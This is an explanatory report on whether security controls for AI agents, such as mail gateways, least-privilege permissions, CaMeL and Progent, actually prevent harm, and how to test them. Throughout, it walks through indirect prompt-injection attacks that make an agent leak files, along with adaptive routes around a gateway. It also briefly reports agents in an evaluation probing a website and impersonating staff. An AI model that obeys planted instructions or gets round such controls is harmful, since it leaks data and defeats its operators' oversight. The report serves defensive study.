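# Evidence that security controls for AI agents prevent harm

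## What must be shown before a control can be said to prevent harm?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, such as sending mail, running code or moving money. Companies that use agents apply controls to them, which are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent, limit or reveal harmful actions. Several organisations publish sets of these controls, known as security frameworks. Whether the controls work depends a good deal on what "work" means.

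The word "agent" has no settled definition, but the usual descriptions agree on the parts. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model and software that equips the model with tools. That software is the agent host, also called a scaffold or harness. The model only produces text. To send an email, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the email tool and fills in the recipient, message and attachment. The agent host reads the tool call, carries it out, and passes the result back to the model as more text. The model then writes its next request.

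An attacker can enter this loop through anything the model reads. The model receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits that weakness. A user can type the malicious instruction (direct prompt injection), or an attacker can plant it in content that the agent will read later, such as a web page or an email (indirect prompt injection). In an early demonstration, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), researchers hid one instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and tied a second one to a search query. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, describes how planted text can alter an agent's reasoning and lead it to use a tool that changes something in the outside world. The agent then reads the changed state and acts on it again.

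When a chatbot falls for an injection, it produces text, and somebody usually still has to act on that text before anything happens. Agents can cause the harm directly, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). This doesn't require an attacker, since NIST also counts as a risk models that nobody has compromised but that pursue the wrong objective. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents taking part in an outside alignment evaluation probed the research group's site and impersonated staff, but reached no private data.

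Developers can train the model to resist injections, companies can restrict the agent's tools and data, and people can approve its riskier actions. When judging evidence, the distinction between detectors and deterministic controls matters more than where a control is applied. A detector tries to recognise malicious content or behaviour, usually with a trained model, and is sometimes wrong. A deterministic control allows or blocks actions by fixed rules, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. Many deterministic controls come from ordinary computer security, but their record there can't be assumed to hold for agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST that established principles remain relevant but need adapting before they deal with agents satisfactorily.

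### An agent that reads mail and sends files

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant agent that reads incoming mail, opens documents on the shared drive and can send files. An attacker emails the company an ordinary-looking invoice query, with an instruction in white text at the bottom to find the current price list and send it to an outside address. The agent reads the email and follows the instruction.

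The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, uses nearly the same case. The attack needs an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate externally, a combination some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". One of the brief's remedies is to allow outbound mail only to approved recipients.

The company in the example does roughly this. It installs a gateway, a program through which the agent's outgoing mail has to pass, and the gateway blocks any file addressed to someone who is not on an approved list. It is a deterministic control: the gateway does not try to judge whether the mail looks suspicious. The head of security then tells the board that the gateway prevents the agent from leaking files. That sentence could mean any of six things:

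1. The requirement is stated. A company rule forbids the agent to send files to unlisted recipients.
2. The control is built. The gateway is running and blocks such a file.
3. It checks the relevant actions. Every route by which the agent could send a file out leads through the gateway.
4. It stops known attacks. Injection mails of the kinds already on record no longer get a file out.
5. It stops attackers who adapt. People who know about the gateway, and plan around it, fail too.
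6. Less harm occurs in the field. The company loses fewer files than it would have lost otherwise.

### How the claims come apart

A company can approve a policy that requires a gateway and still have no gateway enforcing it. Installation may be delayed until next year's budget, or the gateway may be set to log violations without blocking them because someone complained. A reviewer who reads only the policy can confirm that the requirement exists, but not that it is enforced.

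Suppose the gateway now works properly. A tester tells the agent to mail a file to a private address, and the gateway blocks it. But the agent can also attach files to calendar invitations, create public links on the shared drive and upload documents through web forms, none of which go through the mail system. Coverage is the share of the agent's possible kinds of action that pass a point where the control can check them. If we count only the routes by which a file can leave, coverage here is one in four. An attacker who asks for a public link gets the price list, and the gateway's log shows no sign of it. Giving the agent a new tool can also reduce coverage, even if the gateway hasn't changed.

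The engineers then send all four routes through the gateway. This gives it complete coverage, but it can still make wrong decisions. For example, it might accept any address that contains an approved supplier's domain name, which would let through an address that begins with that name and ends with the attacker's own domain. Lookalike addresses are an old trick in mail fraud, so the gateway would be failing to stop a known attack.

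They fix the comparison and replay 300 recorded injection mails, each of which asks for a file to be sent to an outside address, and no file leaves. The result is real, but the people who wrote those mails didn't know about the approved list. An attacker who does will use an approved address instead. Suppose the list includes a supplier's help desk, whose software copies every attachment to everyone named on a support ticket. The attacker opens a ticket, then plants an instruction that makes the agent send the price list to the help desk with that ticket number in the subject line. The gateway applies its rule correctly, and the attacker still receives the price list.

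There is little published research on how well defences withstand adaptive attacks. Baek and colleagues closely examined 22 attack studies that had released code, data or prompts, along with 11 security benchmarks and test environments. They list limited testing against adaptive attacks as one of the weaknesses, but confine this finding to the work they selected. They also warn against confusing threats that have only been described with threats that have been tested on a working agent.

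Finally, a control can withstand every attack aimed at it and make little difference to the harm the company suffers. Suppose the company closes the help-desk route, and skilled testers who know the whole design give up. Losses may still not fall. Perhaps hardly anyone was attacking the agent by mail, and most of the leaks came from the agent attaching one customer's contract to a message for another. The gateway would allow such a message because both customers are on the list. Or the thieves may use employees' passwords instead.

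The last of the six claims does not imply the others. Losses could fall in a year when attackers were busy with another industry, even if the gateway was only recording violations and not blocking them. A fall in losses is therefore not proof that the control is sound, and losses may not fall even if it is.

Computer security has long drawn some of these distinctions. NIST's glossary defines a *security control assessment* as an evaluation of whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) treats measures of implementation, effectiveness, efficiency and impact separately. Coverage and adaptation are separate items in the list of six because agents make both harder. An agent can often achieve the same result with several tools, and an attacker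 can use plain language to steer it from one tool to another.

### Compared with what?

A control prevents a harm if the harm would happen without the control but does not happen with it. A claim of prevention therefore compares two situations, and it is easy to leave one of them out.

If H₁ is the number of harmful actions completed with the control in place, and H₀ is the number the same attacks would have completed without it, the control prevented H₀ − H₁ of them, or a share of 1 − H₁/H₀. For example, suppose the company sends its own agent 1,000 test mails with planted instructions, and 10 files get out with the gateway switched on, an attack success rate of 1%. If 400 files get out with the gateway switched off, the gateway prevented 390 leaks, or 97.5%. But if the model ignores nearly all the planted instructions by itself, so that 10 files get out either way, the gateway prevented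 nothing. The success rate with the gateway on is 1% in both cases, so the company can't distinguish them without a baseline run, which is the same test with the gateway switched off and everything else alike.

In daily operation there is no second run without the gateway to compare against. Suppose the gateway's log shows 500 blocked files in a month. Some of those were probably proper files for new customers, and forty may come from a single attack that the agent kept retrying, so the number of prevented leaks is probably lower than 500. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish experiments, such as sending an organisation's own staff fake phishing mails, from observation, such as reading its network logs. The company could run an experiment with two copies of its agent and a drive full of dummy files.

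Totals for the whole field mislead for a similar reason. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents across all types of AI systems in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The rise is little evidence that controls are failing, because far more systems were in use and more cases entered the records. Nor would a fall have shown that controls were working. Studying harm in real-world use requires knowing how much use and how many attacks lie behind each count, and having a comparison without the control. Outcome studies of older security standards have to solve the same problem.

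Evaluations also tend to leave out the legitimate work that a control blocks. A gateway with an empty list of approved recipients leaks nothing, but it also stops the agent from sending any files. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the control wrongly blocks or flags. If staff have the agent send 2,000 legitimate files a week and 60 go to customers not yet on the list, the rate is 3%. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes, and it can fall by more or less than the false positive rate suggests. One blocked file may make a twenty-step task fail, or it may only delay the task slightly if a colleague adds the address within a minute.

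Blocking work is harmful in itself, and it can also create new risk. Employees who are tired of refusals ask for whole domains to be put on the approved list, or forward the file from a private account that no gateway monitors. If the company lets them override the gateway with a click, many will do so. Frontier Model Forum suggests that approvals users passively click through may create an illusion of oversight. In the same brief, it says that deterministic controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and utility, and suggests adding detectors. That may well be sensible, but somebody then has to measure the detectors' mistakes too.

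### How much developers disclose

Outsiders have little public information with which to check any of this for the agents on the market. In the broadest survey, the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 items of public information on each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. They found documented third-party tests only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They did not count general compliance audits as tests of the agent.

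Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. For the other 21, the documentation shows at least that some control exists or can be switched on. Published results are much rarer, and many concern the underlying model without the tools and permissions that make it an agent. Four products had their own safety reports (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use). Certificates under general security standards were more common, and only five agents had no documented compliance standard. HubSpot, which sells agents for business workflows, reports a penetration test of its product but gives neither the method nor the results.

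These figures measure a lack of public disclosure, and a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing. Staufer and colleagues used public documents and some correspondence with developers, and ran no experiments on the agents. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The figures do show that a buyer usually cannot check a claim of prevention from public sources. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found ample information about what agents could do and little about safety in the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*. The Index's website presents the 2025 edition, the source of these figures, as the current one, so the figures are now almost a year old, and some of the products have changed since.

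## How precise must a control requirement be to be tested?

A requirement is testable if a system can fail it and if two competent testers looking at the same system would reach the same verdict. "Agents shall have least privilege" meets neither condition well. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access it needs for its work, and most guidance on agents recommends it in some form. One tester sees that the assistant's account has no administrator rights and passes it. Another sees that the account can delete invoices, which nobody has ever asked the assistant to do, and fails it. Both readings are consistent with the rule, because it doesn't specify what the work is or who decides what access the work needs.

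### The parts of a testable requirement

A tester needs six pieces of information. If the company from the running example starts with its shared drive, they might look like this:

| Part | Requirement for the assistant's access to the shared drive |
|---|---|
| Component | The drive's permission system |
| Condition | Whenever a request arrives from the assistant's account, whoever or whatever prompted it |
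| Required behaviour | Allow the assistant to open, list and search files in approved folders; refuse every other request and change nothing |
| Parameter values | Approved folders: price lists, quotations, invoices. Maximum delay after a folder comes off the list: 60 seconds |
| Test method | Send every kind of request the drive accepts, both to an approved folder and to one that is not approved |
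| Pass criterion | Every permitted request succeeds and the drive refuses all others; one exception is a failure |

Suppose the drive accepts 12 kinds of request: open, list, search, create, overwrite, rename, move, copy, delete, restore, share with a named person, and create a public link. The test then goes as follows:

1. The tester puts dummy files in an approved folder and an unapproved one, and records the contents and sharing settings of both.
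2. For the baseline run, the tester sends all 12 requests to each folder from an unrestricted account, resetting the files each time. All 24 should succeed. If public links happen to be broken that day, a later refusal to create one proves nothing.
3. The tester repeats the 24 requests from the assistant's account. The drive should allow three and refuse 21, and the folders should still match the record.
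4. The tester takes the approved folder off the list, waits 60 seconds and tries to open a file in it. The drive should now refuse.

This test leaves out the model because the drive's permissions are a deterministic control. If the tester went through the model and it refused to try, the permissions would go untested. The last step is needed because some systems check an agent's permissions only at start-up, which lets an attacker exploit an old "allow" decision that should no longer apply. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, described this fault in May 2026 guidance written with partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

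The test shows that the account has the permissions on the list, but not that the list is as short as it could be, which is what "least" requires. The company can test that too. The assistant has nine permissions (three actions in each of three folders). The list is minimal if the assistant can complete every approved task with all nine, but fails at least one task when any single permission is removed. Checking this takes ten rounds of the tasks, one with all nine permissions and one with each permission removed. Each round should be repeated several times because agents sometimes fail a task by chance. If the assistant can complete every task without searching the invoices folder, the company should remove that permission.

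The answer depends entirely on T, the set of approved tasks. If the company includes "help the sales team with whatever it needs" in T, almost any permission becomes necessary. An assistant that passes every test so far can still read the price list and mail it to an attacker, because its job includes sending price lists to customers. The mail gateway has to stop that, and it needs its own requirement.

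### How NIST handles this for ordinary systems

US federal agencies, and many companies, choose their controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Because it has to suit very different organisations, many of its controls contain blanks, known as organisation-defined parameters. For example, SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of information, and to test for it at a frequency the organisation sets. A company that runs an AI agent might fill in "monthly, and whenever the agent gets a new tool".

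A companion publication, SP 800-53A, breaks each control down into statements that an assessor marks as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". It gives assessors three methods:

- *Examine*: the assessor inspects documents and settings, here the gateway's configuration, the approved list and the records of earlier exfiltration tests.
- *Interview*: the assessor asks the people who run the gateway how they work, for instance who may add an address to the list and who reads the alerts.
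- *Test*: the assessor operates the control and compares the result with what should happen, for instance by having the agent send a dummy file to an unlisted address.

This is much better than a bare instruction to prevent leaks, but it still leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. SP 800-53A does not require assessors to use all three methods on every control, and they can work at different depths. The parameter in SC-7(10) sets how often the company tests, but not which routes the tests cover. An assessor who tests only email could mark the control as satisfied, while another assessor gets a file out through a public link.

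NIST can narrow such gaps with an overlay, which adapts the catalogue to one kind of system or situation. An overlay selects controls, often starting from one of NIST's standard baselines, and can add parameter values, change the wording or explain how a control applies. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) planned five volumes on AI systems, the last on single agents and groups of agents. It planned to release drafts of the first two, an overview and an overlay for predictive AI, by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June), and expected to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

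Progress seems slower than that. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists use cases for single-agent and multi-agent systems. But as of its update on 20 October 2026, the only overlay text on the page was the January outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. The update also noted that the project's name had changed from COSAiS to COSIS, because a September executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

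A company with a mail assistant therefore has no NIST overlay to test against, and the predictive AI outline gives only a rough idea of how precise one would be. NIST worked through 11 controls in the outline, adding discussion to all of them, recommending a parameter value for one, and changing the wording of none. The recommended value is for how often to scan for vulnerabilities. It calls for scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals", so organisations must still set part of the schedule themselves. On least privilege, the outline has organisations identify the "minimum set of access rights", which adds little to what the two testers already had. Its entry on SC-7(10) is mostly about people extracting the model or its training data, while the company is worried about an agent mailing out the price list. NIST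 presented these as illustrations of the level of detail and asked for comments, so the finished overlays may be more precise.

NIST's other work on agents is also at an early stage. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers open protocols, voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, and research on agent identity and security evaluations. In a related project, NIST published ten design tenets for agent identity systems on 27 October 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the tenets call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for a record of actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every tenet. It has yet to run the demonstrations and write the practice guide that are meant to turn the tenets into guidance engineers can follow.

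### Guidance written for agents

The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is the most detailed of the government documents on deploying agents, but its precision varies. One recommendation on identity management can be tested almost as written, while the next restates the principle of least privilege. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which co-wrote the guidance, issued additional interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace the interim advice.

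In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but companies that deploy such agents may use them too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the technical controls, which include a gateway much like the one in the running example.

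A fourth document, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (2026), is meant for measurement and proposes 55 metrics for testing an agent. Han, Chen and colleagues, who all work at China Mobile, submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires in January 2027 unless someone updates it.

| Guidance | Requirement | Would two testers agree? |
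|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC and partners, May 2026 | Limit permissions to "the minimum scope required for approved tasks" | No, unless they first agree on the tasks and what each one needs |
| ASD's ACSC and partners, May 2026 | Refuse access to every agent or key "not present in the trusted registry" | Mostly; both would present an unregistered key and see what happens |
| UK NCSC, August 2026, as worded by Infosecurity Magazine | Network controls that "deny connectivity by default where possible" | Not if the operator argues that it was impossible |
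| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026, as worded by National Law Review | "strict network allowlists routed through a monitored gateway" | On the routing, yes; on "strict", no |
| Han and colleagues, July 2026 | "Configure the agent with read-only basic permissions and test unauthorized operations" | On a single attempt, probably; on the score, no |

Most of these documents offer advice, so it would be unfair to judge them as test specifications. The problem arises when a company copies the advice into its policy and then reports that it complies. Small additions often make the advice testable. "Where possible" becomes testable if the operator must list every exception with a reason and the name of the person who approved it, because a tester can then try any connection that is not on the list. The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately. To test that, a tester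 would need a time limit in seconds and a rule on whether half-finished tool calls count.

Definitions can matter as much as requirements. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action counts as instructed if the operator or an adversary directed it. If the assistant emails out the price list because an attacker's email contained instructions hidden in white text, the leak is not a control incident, but it might be one if the agent had acted without instructions. A company that counts only control incidents could therefore report none in a year when prompt injections caused dozens of its files to leak.

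OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has documents at both ends of the range of precision. Its *Application Security Verification Standard*, written for ordinary web applications, phrases each requirement as something to verify, such as a minimum password length, and two testers could quickly agree on whether an application meets that one. The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, is a list of risk categories that helps a tester decide what to look for but does not define what counts as passing. Han and colleagues use it this way when they call for attack chains that cover all ten categories.

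Their own draft shows how hard it is to get from a list of risks to a repeatable verdict. Each metric is a pass rate, the number of test cases passed divided by the number run. The tester multiplies the rates by 100 and combines them into one score using weighted averages. An agent is low risk if it scores 80 or more and has no medium-risk or high-risk defects. A score between 60 and 80 is medium risk, and one below 60 is high risk. But testers can adjust the weights to suit the agent and the business. Suppose an agent scores 90, 85, 45 and 85 on the four groups of metrics. Equal weights give it 76, which is medium risk. If a tester gives the weak group a weight of 10% and the others 30% each, it scores 82.5, which is high enough for the low-risk band. The rule about defects limits how much the weights can change the rating, provided the testers agree on how serious each defect is.

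The draft includes a trial on OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. Under the definition of the least-privilege metric, testers give the agent read-only access and then attempt forbidden operations. The results table instead describes a check of the machine's permissions and network controls, and gives 0 points with no number of test cases. In another test, OpenClaw noticed that a link to a research paper was wrong when it ran on one model and blindly downloaded the file when it ran on another. Both outcomes went into a single score of 0, so it is unclear which system failed. Han and colleagues weight the metrics equally within each group, yet they report 25 points for the group on the model itself, where both metrics scored 0. OpenClaw would be high risk either way, but a second tester could not reproduce the number from the same results.

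### Fixed rules or outcomes?

The requirement for the shared drive is prescriptive, meaning it specifies what the company must set up. An outcome-based requirement would state only the result, such as that the agent sends no company file to anyone who isn't entitled to it. NIST publishes both kinds, with a catalogue of controls in SP 800-53 and high-level outcomes in its Cybersecurity Framework. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes NIST's first attempt to apply those outcomes to AI, a December 2025 draft that gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3.

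Prescriptive rules are easier to act on because an engineer knows what to configure, and a buyer can put the rule in a contract and check it. This matters even when guidance is voluntary, since NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards and regulators' expectations, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out. A supplier that could lose a contract over the word "minimum" has good reason to want that word defined beforehand.

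The usual objection to precise rules is that they go out of date, and that people can meet them without becoming any safer. For years many organisations made their staff change passwords every few months. In 2017 NIST advised against the practice, because people tended to choose weaker passwords and change them in predictable ways. Agents change faster than passwords do, so precise rules for them may go out of date sooner. If the drive's supplier adds a thirteenth kind of request, the company's test will still pass without trying it. A company can also meet a rule that demands a list of approved recipients by listing every domain it has ever written to. Supporters of prescriptive rules can reply that the values likely to change belong in parameters, which an organisation can update without rewriting the control. This only helps if somebody keeps the parameters up to date.

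Outcome-based requirements work better when the technology changes. A ban on leaks covers calendar invitations, public links and routes that don't exist yet, and it lets the company replace the gateway with something better. An outcome can also be precise enough to test. For example, the company could require that testers who know the whole design fail to extract any dummy file in 300 attempts. Critics of outcome-based requirements object that nobody can fail a requirement to have "appropriate safeguards", but that is because the phrase is vague.

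If each attack attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. So 300 failed attempts in a row are fairly good evidence that the success rate is below 1% for attacks like the ones the testers tried. If the assistant receives a thousand such attacks a year, a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly ten leaks.

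Requirements that specify a precise outcome are harder to test. Three hundred skilled attempts take far more work than 24 requests to a shared drive. Testers are also less likely to agree than they are on the drive requirement, which was part of its appeal, because a better team may get a file out where a weaker one failed. The company probably needs both kinds of requirement, with the drive test running every night and the attack exercise perhaps once or twice a year. If the nightly test keeps passing and the attackers still get a file out, the company has to rewrite its rules.

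## What does a reference implementation show?

A reference implementation is working software that shows how to carry out a specification or design. A requirement can be precise enough to test but impossible to build, or two careful teams may build it and get products that behave differently. Developers usually discover these problems by writing the program. In the gateway example, the reference implementation supports the second of the six claims, that the control exists and runs.

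### How standards bodies use working code

The IETF has long asked for running code as well as documents. Under its 2011 rules, a protocol becomes a full Internet Standard only after at least two independent implementations have worked together and been used widely and successfully. Independence matters because a single team fills gaps in the text with its own assumptions without noticing. Suppose a standard let companies share lists of approved recipients between gateways, and defined the entry "supplier.example" as approving "that domain". One team's gateway would pass mail to billing.supplier.example and another's would block it. The teams would discover the ambiguity once their gateways shared a list.

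Most IETF protocols stay at an earlier stage, Proposed Standard, which usually requires no implementation. The IETF therefore encourages including an implementation status section in drafts, which lists who has built what, how much of the draft each implementation covers and how mature it is. The editors remove the section before publication because it would soon be out of date.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for web pages and browsers, wants evidence of adequate implementation experience before finalising a specification. Working groups usually aim for two independent implementations of each feature and publish an implementation report, typically a table of tests and the browsers that pass them. This process is good at catching features that are impractical to build, because the group can drop a feature if no second browser maker can or will build it.

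NIST can be stricter for cryptography, because an encryption algorithm has exactly one right output for a given key and message. NIST's validation programme gives a vendor's product a large set of inputs, known as test vectors, and checks that the outputs are correct. A gateway could have test vectors too, such as 500 addresses with the right verdict for each. They would have exposed the faulty comparison that let lookalike domains through.

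All three procedures compare a program with a specification or with another program. None of them involves an attacker or compares losses with and without the product. When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL in 2014, the encryption software was running on a large share of the world's web servers and worked with practically every browser. The bug let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords. An encryption routine can also pass every test vector even if the product stores its key in a readable file.

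### The reference monitor

For controls that allow or block actions, computer security has had a standard design since 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in a study for the US Air Force. The name comes from the references that programs make to data, and has nothing to do with reference implementations. A reference monitor checks every access against a policy, and it has to meet three conditions:

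- *Always invoked*: no action can take effect without passing the monitor. The gateway failed this when the agent could also share files through calendar invitations.
- *Tamper-proof*: nobody the monitor is meant to restrain can change it. If the agent can edit the file that holds the approved list, an attacker can have it add an address first.
- *Small enough to verify*: people can examine the whole monitor and convince themselves that it is correct. This is realistic for a few hundred lines of code, but not for a language model.

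*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses these conditions as a checklist for agent defences that enforce a policy outside the model. Two of the best known, CaMeL and Progent, have public code and would handle the company's price list differently from the gateway.

### CaMeL keeps the plan away from the data

Suppose an employee tells the assistant, "Find the invoice that this morning's query is about and send it to Dana in accounts." The query is the attacker's email, which contains an instruction in white text to send out the price list.

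CaMeL, from Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, walks through a similar request. For the company it would go like this:

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: fetch this morning's query, extract the invoice number, open that invoice, send it to Dana.
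2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To get the invoice number, the interpreter hands the email to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The white text may fool this model, but all the model can do is return a wrong invoice number.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, two kinds of tag that *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls sources and readers. A value computed from the email inherits the email's tags.
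5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy for that tool.

The program has no step that sends anything outside, so the hidden instruction can't make it do so, and at worst Dana gets the wrong invoice.

The tags matter when the employee asks for something slightly different, such as "send the invoice to the address given in the email". The address then has to come from the attacker's text, so keeping the planning model away from that text doesn't help. Willison, who proposed the two-model design in 2023, credits the DeepMind paper with finding this flaw. CaMeL tags the address as coming from an untrusted email, so the interpreter can block the message or ask the employee.

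A fixed plan can still leave the attacker some influence. If the program contains a choice, such as "if the email is a complaint, forward it to legal", an attacker who sends the email can decide which branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, calls this branch steering and permits it by design.

The share of tasks CaMeL is reported to solve differs between versions of its paper. The abstract of the first version, from March 2025, reports 67% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks, but doesn't name the model. A revised version reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the 77% and 84% figures to OpenAI's o3 model under attack. They report that CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended system. Tokens are the units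 of text that providers charge for.

The DeepMind team reported no successful injections within its threat model, the set of attacks the design is meant to stop. The AgentDojo benchmark recorded two, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains both. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said, which the team considers out of scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as an attack.

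Public code lets other people check such results, and two reruns found much lower utility. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that this version completed only 29 of 97 tasks (29.9%) when it wasn't under attack. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models. It completed 67% and 71% of the runs with its policies switched off, and 37.5% with either model when they were on. The drop is large, though the percentages are rough because there were so few tasks.

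With CaMeL's policies switched off as a baseline, 5 of 622 completed attack runs across the two models succeeded, compared with none of 588 with the policies on. On this benchmark, the policies roughly halved utility to stop attacks that succeeded less than 1% of the time without them. They might block more attacks if an attacker deliberately targeted data flows. Garby and colleagues judge that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in the plan, so separating the models should generally be enough to stop it. But they ran no agent without the separation, and some of the attacks may have failed because the models ignored them.

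### Progent checks each call against rules

Progent leaves the agent as it is and puts a check between the agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe the policy as a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool depending on the call's arguments. For the employee's first request, the steps would be:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a language model turns the request into rules. The agent may read this morning's query, open files in the invoices folder, and send mail only if the recipient is Dana.
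2. The agent reads the attacker's email. The hidden text fools it, and it makes a tool call to send the price list to the outside address.
3. Progent compares the call with the rules. No rule allows that recipient, so it blocks the call and returns an error message.
4. The agent carries on and sends Dana the invoice.

The hidden text fooled the model here, but the file still didn't leak. Progent is simpler than CaMeL, and developers can add it to an existing agent with a few lines of code. But it doesn't track where data came from. If the rule for sending mail restricts the recipient but not the attachment, the hidden text can make the agent send Dana any file the agent can read. Shi and colleagues treat attacks that use only the permissions a task needs as outside Progent's scope.

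Rules written at the start are often too narrow, because the agent learns what a task requires as it works. After a tool call, a language model can propose new rules, but it may already have read the attacker's text. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules allow only what the old ones already allowed, Progent adopts them automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The company can have a person decide, or set Progent to always or never approve expansions. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions.

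Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that AgentDojo utility went from 79.4% to 76.3% without attacks and from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack. Utility can rise under attack because an agent whose malicious call is blocked may go back to its real task. The first set of rules accounted for most of the reduction in attack success, since the rate was already down to 2.5% when those rules were never changed. The failures on ASB mostly involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones.

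Independent researchers got somewhat worse results here too. In the *SecureClaw* rerun of Progent, 24 of 629 attacks succeeded (3.8%), and the agent completed 60.8% of tasks when it wasn't under attack. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference, because Shi and colleagues had excluded two that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. In a study mainly about adaptive attacks, Narisetty and colleagues needed about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent as without it. They used a small open model, so the ratio may differ with other models.

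Neither system meets Anderson's conditions automatically. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it misses tools built into the agent that bypass the proxy, so it is not always invoked. Progent's check is small, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that a policy written by a language model is hard to verify. CaMeL's interpreter is ordinary code that people can inspect. Garby and colleagues inspected it and found mistakes, including one that made an untrusted value trusted when it was inserted into longer text.

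### A specification tested by its own author

The Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS) is a specification for securing agents while they run, and Symbiont is its reference implementation. The company ThirdKey AI wrote both. OATS covers more than Progent does, including cryptographic identities for agents and tools and a tamper-evident log. It has seven core requirements.

ThirdKey AI's *OATS v1.3.0*, a press release, reports that tests have validated five of the seven. Across 874 adversarial runs, agents attempted 263 forbidden tool calls and Symbiont executed none. The number of attempts matters more than the number of runs, because a run without a forbidden attempt doesn't test the gate, and at least 611 runs had none. If the attempts were independent, 263 failures would make a success rate above about 1.1% unlikely for similar attempts.

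The comparison with other environments is better evidence because it shows that the attacks work without Symbiont. For four kinds of attack, none of 560 attempts escaped Symbiont, while 88–98% escaped two ordinary Python environments with the same lures and models. Symbiont was less effective against attacks hidden in the content of an otherwise permitted call. GPT-5 got past the checks about 16% of the time, and six other models did so 1–4% of the time.

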